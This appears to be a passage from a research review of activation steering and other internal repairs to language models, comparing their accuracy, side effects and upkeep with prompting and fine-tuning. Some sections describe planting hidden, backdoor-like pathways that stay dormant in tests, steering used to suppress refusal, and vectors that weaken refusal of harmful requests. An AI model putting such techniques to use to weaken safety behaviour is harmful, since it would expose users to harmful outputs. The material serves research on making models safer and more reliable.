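Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, check selected attention heads at each token, so that they can intervene near the error itself:

1. Sample several solutions to each training problem, and keep the problems that the model solves only some of the time. For each head, subtract its average output on right solutions from its average on wrong ones.
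2. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences across problems. Let these be the rows of a matrix $B$.
3. On a new problem, measure how far the head's output $a$ has moved along these directions from its average on right solutions, $\mu$. If $\lVert B(a-\mu)\rVert^2$ exceeds a threshold, remove some or all of that movement:

$$a'=a-\alpha B^{\top}B\,(a-\mu).$$

The correction leaves everything perpendicular to the chosen directions unchanged. It was compared with three methods that act at every token: Inference-Time Intervention; angular steering, which rotates activations by a fixed angle; and contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions with those of a smaller model.

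| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, programming | Gemma 4 E4B, mathematics | Gemma 4 E4B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 47.8% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 56.0% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 49.8% | 57.3% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Angular steering | 50.6% | 59.1% | 56.6% | 51.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 49.2% | 59.1% | 60.4% | 43.3% |
| Gated correction | 53.0% | 60.4% | 64.8% | 60.4% |

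All three methods without a trigger lowered Gemma's score on the HumanEval programming test, while the gated correction raised it. The gain is about seven problems out of only 164, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after the repair overlap widely. Counting the problems the repair fixed and the ones it broke would be more informative.

The 5.2-point gain for Llama on mathematics came from the best settings. Four of the six settings that Li and colleagues report gained only 1.4 to 2.4 points on the same test. Every reported setting helped, while Inference-Time Intervention scored between 21.4% and 49.8% depending on its settings, and did worst at high strength. Li and colleagues kept their own method to a more cautious range of settings.

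They also didn't report results for the same correction without the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from gating. The gate may not be very selective, because they set the threshold at a percentile of the scores for tokens in correct solutions. At the 99th percentile, for example, a correct solution of 200 tokens would still trigger about two corrections per head.

Researchers have built similar gates for safety. According to the overview in *ALTSTEER* (2026), CAST adds a refusal vector only when the prompt's activations match a certain pattern, SafeSwitch uses a trained safety probe, and AdaSteer varies the vector's strength. A safety gate has an advantage over one for mathematics, because a request is often recognisably harmful before the model starts to answer.

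### Internal states that the model never produces

An intervention can also fail because it creates off-distribution activations, which are unlike those the model produces by itself. Training may not have shaped how later layers respond to such activations.

Patching can easily combine activation values that don't naturally occur together. Suppose a model's activations for some class of input fill a circle of radius 1, and two of them lie at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Copying the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching coordinates this way must eventually produce a point outside the original shape, for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also tested adding averaged vectors, patching trained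 directions and reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders, and all three moved activations outside their natural distribution.

Leaving the distribution does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which it does matter. A network has three hidden units:

$$u_1=\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),$$
$$u_2=\max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

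It chooses class A if any unit is positive. The natural inputs for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$, which activates $u_1$, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which activates $u_2$. The inputs for class B, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, activate no units. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$.

Adding this vector to either B input makes the network choose A, as intended, but for $(0,0,1,0)$ it does so by activating $u_3$, which no natural input activates. Makelov and colleagues found this kind of hidden pathway by training a direction to change the answer, whereas here an ordinary difference between two averages is enough to activate one.

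The hidden route can also change behaviour in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, whose score depends on $u_3$ and a separate context signal. The original network never outputs C while the context signal is below 1, but after the intervention it outputs C once the signal exceeds 0.75. Tests with the signal below 0.75 would show a successful repair and miss the new error.

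Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect such routes in real language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

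Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones was a poor safeguard. On a task with "he" or "she" as the answer, two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying successes that used a planted pathway, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The altered activations in these successes tended to be closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

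Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron later in the network back into the range it takes when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The test's AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

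In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. These interventions included steering vectors at up to five times the natural difference between the averages. This is reassuring for simple repairs, but the tasks were short sentences with two candidate answers. The same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted successes that used unusual combinations of normal values, so it could have missed similar successes in these models.

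Liu and Chen accept that using an unnatural route may not matter to someone who only wants to control behaviour. But tests on ordinary prompts provide little evidence of how an unused route will behave elsewhere, so a repair that relies on one needs testing in more contexts.

### Backup heads that take over

When a repair removes an attention head, other heads may compensate, as they did in the Pythia models. In GPT-2 Small's task with John and Mary, three heads contribute most to the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs cut the lead by a further 0.57, which confirms that they were compensating.

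Gong and colleagues studied heads that support correct answers, so their results don't show how often faulty heads have backups. But they do show that scores measured in the intact model can't rule out backups, because a backup that contributes nothing until another head fails looks the same as an irrelevant head.

Their method measures each head twice. Let $E(u)$ be the size of the change in the model's output when head $u$ is removed from the intact model, and $E(u\mid S)$ the size of the change when the set $S$ is already missing. The score is

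$$\text{score}(u)=E(u\mid S)-E(u).$$

A backup scores high because it matters much more once $S$ is removed. With the three main heads as $S$, the score identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

The method works less well where nobody has already mapped the backups. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of heads, the scores agreed in direction with measured compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected helped complete a circuit more than random heads did, but they beat a stronger control, the heads ranked next for the same job, in only five.

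Backups also make it unsafe to predict the combined effect of several changes by testing each one separately and adding up the results. Removing the three main heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added up. Anyone combining several repairs therefore has to test them together, much as repeated weight edits require checks for accumulated damage.

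### Settings that fail on another model

Most of the repairs covered so far come from studies of a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 simple tasks such as giving a country's capital. For each model on each task, they compared accuracy using the vector with accuracy using five worked examples in the prompt.

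| Share of model-task pairs that reached | 50% of the accuracy with examples | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors came close to matching the worked examples in only a fifth of cases. Searching for better settings helped a great deal, but the resulting figures are optimistic because the researchers reported the best result for each task on a test set of just 50 word pairs. They tried eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which comes to 2,048 combinations in a model with 32 layers. Even the results without a search over heads and strengths use the best layer.

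The best settings varied widely between models. The original study of function vectors needed only ten heads in GPT-J. Mistral 7B v0.3 needed 128 heads before the vector had any clear effect on naming countries' capitals, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of all its heads. This also casts doubt on the idea that a few heads carry the task in every model. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but none explained the differences.

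Larger models may respond better, since task vectors worked reasonably well in that test on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors, so settings may not carry over even between two versions of the same model.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a steering strength tuned on single chat messages can be substantially wrong when the model works as an agent. A developer who uses a repaired chat model as an agent would therefore have to tune and test the repair again.

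### What steering does to other behaviour

The most systematic measurement of side effects is by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing initiative or admitting uncertainty, and built a steering vector for each. They tested the vectors that worked (about 50 per model) in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

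Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full strength range. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

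Not all of these changes are damage. Many of the 67 behaviours overlap, and a model that shows more initiative will also explain more and be less concise. One such pattern, from terse to elaborate, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. However, roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed this pattern.

The effects were also hard to predict from the vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on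 refusal, so low similarity isn't evidence that a vector is safe.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured how five steering methods affected safety in three models with two to eight billion parameters. The methods were used to reduce false statements, reduce bias or suppress refusal, the last to test the models' robustness. Across 18 datasets, the largest side effects were on social behaviour, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, where scores fell by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against false statements moved political answers up to 25% to the right in one case and up to 28% to the left in another.

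These are the worst cases. To summarise the side effects of a method, Siu and colleagues use

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on one of the $n$ datasets outside the goal. The summary counts improvements and losses alike, and it can hide concentrated damage. A 40-point fall on one of 16 datasets, with no change on the others, gives a value of only 10 points. Their main experiments also discarded any setting that changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit. Large side effects still occurred, so passing such a check doesn't make a repair safe.

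Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models more willing to follow ordinary requests or to answer in a structured data format. Both made every model tested refuse fewer harmful requests, and the vector for willingness had the larger effect. If a repair aims only at accuracy, testing accuracy alone would miss this loss of safety.

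Strong steering can damage the text. When Sun and colleagues used their vector to prolong reasoning, fewer than 1% of solutions fell into repetitive loops at strengths up to 0.5. Looping became common from about 0.8, so extra length no longer meant more reasoning. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), doubling the strength of one vector lowered the answers' judged coherence from 6.83 to 4.12. The behaviour score fell back to its unsteered level of 6.71, although an internal measure of the vector's effect kept rising. Similarly, in the experiment on bad medical advice, the multiple-choice scores improved while the written answers didn't.

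Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a model, is not a reliable substitute for reading or testing the answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Inference-Time Intervention raised perplexity on Llama's GSM8K solutions from 1.20 to 1.34, but accuracy fell by only half a point. On a second programming test, it lowered perplexity from 2.98 to 2.25, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

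### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to keep interventions weak. At the highest strength tested, Inference-Time Intervention cut Llama's mathematics score from 47.8% to between 21% and 31%. At the two lower strengths, the score stayed within about two points of the original. A weak intervention may repair less, so the choice of strength should depend on both how many answers it corrects and how many it breaks.

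A repair can also include a constraint that protects the model's behaviour on inputs the repair isn't meant to affect. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a refusal intervention that should have almost no effect on the activations of ordinary requests. In its examples, the intervention moved the activations of harmful requests towards refusal and left those of harmless requests largely unchanged. As with the protected directions in weight editing, the protection is less certain for requests unlike the sample used to learn it.

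Liu and Chen tried training directions with a penalty that keeps later activations close to natural ones. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2, the share of successes that relied on planted single-neuron pathways fell from over 98% to under 5%, while the success rate fell modestly, from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented training from using the directions that normally carry the answer, most of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. The penalty helps when a natural route is available, but they tested it only on GPT-2.

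Grant and colleagues tried a similar constraint, training directions so that patched activations resemble natural ones with the same meaning. In small artificial networks, this improved results on classes left out of training. Across 30 runs, directions that produced less natural activations in training did worse on new classes. They warn that staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden routes but can't exclude them.

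Ong and colleagues' forecasts could help decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests. The researchers learn from ordinary text how a change in one layer usually carries through to a later layer, and train a probe at that later layer for each behaviour. They can then estimate a steering vector's side effects without running the steered model. For the major side effects the forecasts flagged, they got the direction right in 68–78% of cases.

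The net-benefit formula also shows how large those tests need to be. If a repair breaks none of $n$ right answers, the true rate of breakage is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. In the example with 90% accuracy, ruling out a net loss takes about 90 right answers with none broken. For a model with 99% accuracy, it takes about 1,000. In Tai's check, the unrelated activation broke none of 20 right answers in Llama, which is still consistent with a true breakage rate of up to 14%.

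A larger test set helps only if it resembles the prompts the model will receive. The detector's score dropped from 0.87 to 0.60 on familiar kinds of problems in a freer format, and testing it on thousands more problems in the original format would not have revealed this weakness.

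## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and visible reasoning

An internal repair that passes every test for side effects is still worth using only if it achieves something that a prompt, ordinary training or a few written steps of reasoning can't achieve as easily. Adding a sentence to the prompt, for example, requires no access to the model's internals and no search for the right layer.

### Vectors, worked examples and training in multilingual recall

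Lu and colleagues compared their translation and recall vectors with a three-step prompting method, in which the model translated the question into English, answered it, and translated the answer back. The vectors gave higher accuracy, even though the researchers scored the prompting method leniently, accepting the answer anywhere in the first five tokens. The prompting method's errors built up from one step to the next. In one case, the model translated a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* as a question about the cathedral, and then answered "Latin".

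This was a weak baseline because the model had only three billion parameters and was apparently the base version, which isn't specifically trained to follow instructions. A model that translates reliably would lose much less at each step.

Fine-tuning did better overall than the vectors. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 40% of the facts for 30 passes, using two GPUs, and kept the best version. The vectors came closest to fine-tuning in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They were also competitive on relations left out of training.

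Five worked examples in the prompt beat the recall vector too. Lu and colleagues point out that users can't be expected to supply several facts to look up one. But a developer could automatically put examples in front of every question, and building the recall vector already requires such examples. Comparing the vector with a fixed, mixed set of examples would show whether one set can work for all relations and languages, as the vector does.

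### Writing out the intermediate step

For two-step queries, asking for each half in turn ("The performer of Imagine is", then "The spouse of John Lennon is") works much better than back-patching. Biran and colleagues tried back-patching only on failed queries whose halves the model could answer separately, so asking for the halves in turn gets all of them right by construction. Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of them, even with the best layers chosen for each query afterwards.

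In practice, the model would have to split the question itself, and it might do so badly. Biran and colleagues expected visible reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching but didn't test this.

The way the model processes text gives good reason to agree with them. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the first layer as ordinary input, so every layer can use it. Like back-patching, visible reasoning therefore sends a late result back to the early layers, but in a form that the model has processed throughout its training. Visible reasoning requires one run of the model for each extra token, while back-patching requires one partial rerun. If a single pair of layers worked for most queries, back-patching might be useful when answers must be very fast.

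### Prompts against bad medical advice

In the exploratory experiment on bad medical advice, instructing the fine-tuned model to be safe helped little. It gave 10 safe and 23 unsafe answers to the 36 questions, compared with 3 safe and 29 unsafe without the instruction. Including three safe example answers in the prompt worked much better, giving 23 safe and 9 unsafe answers. Copying 17 attention heads from the original model gave 27 safe answers and 1 unsafe answer.

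The difference between 23 and 27 safe answers could easily be chance, but the difference between 9 and 1 unsafe answers is harder to attribute to chance and matters more in medicine. This is one of the clearest cases of an internal repair beating a reasonable prompt, although the evidence comes from one fine-tuned model and one set of questions.

A developer who chose between the prompts by multiple-choice score would have picked the wrong one. The safety instruction scored slightly higher than the examples (12.7 compared with 11.7 logits), but the examples produced more than twice as many safe answers.

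The experiment did not include retraining, the more serious alternative. Training on a single refusal had restored safety in several models damaged by harmful examples, though it failed after some kinds of fine-tuning. Where retraining works, there is no need to run a second model on every token.

### Targeted and ordinary safety training

Miao and colleagues trained only the English safety pathway and compared their method with eleven others. The table gives attack success rates for some of them, averaged over five languages. DPO is a standard form of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. MPO is designed for multilingual safety.

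| Training | Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80% | 12.32% | 24.39% | 34.92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.92% | 11.17% | 10.56% | 25.02% |
| DPO | 2.89% | 11.49% | 6.91% | 17.08% |
| MPO | 2.19% | 7.36% | 3.11% | 6.22% |
| Safety neurons | 1.00% | 3.30% | 1.81% | 5.27% |
| Safety pathway | 0.19% | 2.29% | 1.00% | 4.58% |

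The standard methods may look worse here than they are. In a second comparison, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's weights and got rates of 0.74% on AdvBench-x and 8.89% on MultiJail, far below the 10.56% and 25.02% in the table. The second comparison covered a different set of languages, but the untrained model's rates were only three to four points lower than in the table, so the training data or settings probably differed too.

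In the second comparison, LoRA also came close to the pathway method. On MultiJail, the two tied at 2.54% in Gemma, and in Llama LoRA scored 5.94% and the pathway method 4.97%. LoRA did slightly better on AdvBench-x in Llama. The pathway method was far ahead only in Qwen (8.3% on MultiJail, compared with 24.9% for LoRA), and Qwen's results were already the hardest to explain.

The targeted method seems to do less damage to other abilities than fine-tuning does. Miao and colleagues report that full fine-tuning changed scores on multilingual mathematics and knowledge tests the most, and that LoRA lowered them noticeably. After pathway training, Llama's mathematics score went from 40.67% to 40.93% and its knowledge score from 51.85% to 51.40%. But the method needs more data than ordinary training, because it uses the same refusals in several languages plus about 1,800 examples per language to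 find the pathway.

### Benchmarks of steering against prompting

These comparisons each cover one kind of failure, and most come from researchers promoting a repair. Benchmarks built to compare many methods offer a broader test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, answer ordinary instructions while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score was

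$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. The average scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

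The difference of averages, which many of the repairs in earlier sections use, did poorly. Training the intervention helped a lot. In the smaller model, LoReFT, a trained intervention that Wu and colleagues class as fine-tuning, matched prompting. In the larger model, prompting rose to about 1.07 while LoReFT stayed near 0.77. Bigger models follow instructions better, so the gap may be wider in even larger models.

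*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later improved the internal methods by using tagged posts from online forums to label sparse autoencoder features and choosing a separate steering strength for each feature. The selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions.

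Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally on all tokens. They trained a method that imitates a prompt by setting the steering strength for each token. It compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*, but it needs a working prompt to imitate.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then tested 23 methods, including this one, on the same two Gemma models and measured many more side effects, such as those on mathematics, knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Some activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had a larger average side effect. That average weights eleven measures equally, so a developer who cares about only a few of them might rank the methods differently.

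They also chose each method's strength on English instructions and then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the smaller model, with ratings again from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept rating, English / other languages | Loss of relevance, English / other languages | Share of overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 100% |
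| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 92% |
| Vector trained to imitate a prompt | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 46% |

The concept carried over to the other languages even with the simplest vector, but the answers became much less relevant. A developer who checked only for the intended change would have missed the drop in relevance.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares steering towards personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Prompting scored about 3.0 at every level. Activation methods could match or beat prompting at the least detailed level but fell behind as the goals became more specific.

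### When an instruction doesn't help

All these goals are easy to put into words, but the fixes for many of the failures in the earlier sections are not. Telling a model to mention a bridge specifies the whole task, whereas telling it to reason correctly doesn't explain how to do so.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of goal. The table compares prompting with the best internal method for each task. Choosing that method after seeing the results biases the comparison towards internal methods.

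| Task and model | No intervention | Prompt | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules, Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Format rules, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| Format rules, Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |
| Tool use over several turns, Qwen3-8B | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Tool use over several turns, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Tool use over several turns, Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
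| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 81.4% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 50.4% | 47.9% | 51.1% |

The format rules included writing in lower case and ending with a fixed sentence. No internal method produced the fixed sentence. This fits the idea that a vector can shift a general tendency but can't easily specify exact words.

Prompting lost its advantage on tool use and mathematics, where it barely helped and sometimes did harm. The internal methods didn't help much either. On mathematics, the best one solved two to nine more problems out of 280. The gains also didn't transfer reliably. In Llama, the method that did best on this test lowered the score on a harder competition from two problems out of 30 to one.

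Another task was to judge whether an agent's next action was safe. The best internal method slightly beat prompting in Qwen and Gemma, but the highest accuracy of any method in any model was 51%. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so neither prompting nor the internal methods produced a usable judge.

When prompting is not enough, fine-tuning is the harder baseline to beat. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with steering on judging whether an argument is valid, regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning scored 98.6 in English and steering 95.0, on a measure that penalises bias towards believable conclusions. Steering was slightly ahead in other languages with plentiful training data (85.4 against 84.6) and behind in languages with little (65.3 against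 70.1). Across the models tested, steering also sharply reduced performance on factual knowledge, because it worked by suppressing the content of the arguments.

### What each remedy requires

Accuracy is only part of the cost. The remedies differ in what a developer needs in order to set them up and keep them working:

| Remedy | Access | Needed to set it up | Extra work for each answer | After a model update |
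|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or worked examples | Text only | A few examples at most | Longer prompt | Test again |
| Visible reasoning | Text only | Usually nothing | More tokens to generate | Test again |
| Fine-tuning or LoRA | Weights or a training service | Training examples | Almost none | Train again |
| Steering vector or scaled heads | Activations | Working cases, and failures for choosing layer and strength | Almost none | Recompute and tune again |
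| Back-patching | Activations | Failures with known answers | Second pass through some layers | Search for layers again |
| Copying from an original model | Activations of both models | Failures for choosing what to copy | Second model runs on every token | Search again |
| Training selected parts | Weights | Training examples and data for finding the parts | None | Find the parts and train again |

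Most companies that use a model through its developer's service can only send and receive text, so internal repairs are available mainly to the developer and to users of models with published weights.

Upkeep may be the largest overlooked drawback of redirecting computation. A vector or a list of attention heads is specific to one set of weights, so it may have to be found again when the model is updated, whereas a written instruction usually still works.

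Simple vectors need less data than training does. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a vector computed as a difference of averages reached much of its full effect with only a few examples, while LoRA and several trained interventions needed more. But its full effect was small, so such a vector is mostly useful for finding out whether a better one is worth training.

### Where internal repairs have an advantage

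An internal repair is hardest to replace with a prompt when users may try to undo it. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to keep a model from mentioning a concept. Attacks written into the prompt defeated an instruction to avoid the concept, but the vectors kept working. A persuasive attack can outweigh the instruction because both are text, whereas the vector acts whatever the user writes. Fine-tuning shares this advantage, since users can't remove it through the prompt.

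Unlike a prompt, a vector also has a strength that a developer can adjust without retraining. Yang and colleagues consider this the main remaining reason to use activation steering, because high strengths can express a concept more fully than a prompt does, although they have side effects.

Others see the methods' main value in diagnosis. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with a feature as controlled damage, which makes it less useful in production, but researchers can use it to test whether a feature has the effect its label suggests. *AxBench* offers some support for this view, because the difference of averages steered poorly but was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. Its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.93 for asking a language model. This advantage is small, and a simple count of words reached 0.91, so the detection task was fairly easy.

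Diagnosing a failure can also show which ordinary remedy to try. Lu and colleagues traced most of their model's errors to recall, so a developer would focus training on recall rather than translation. Such a diagnosis doesn't always require looking inside the model. Chen and colleagues used only the probabilities of the model's answers to distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it had but didn't use.
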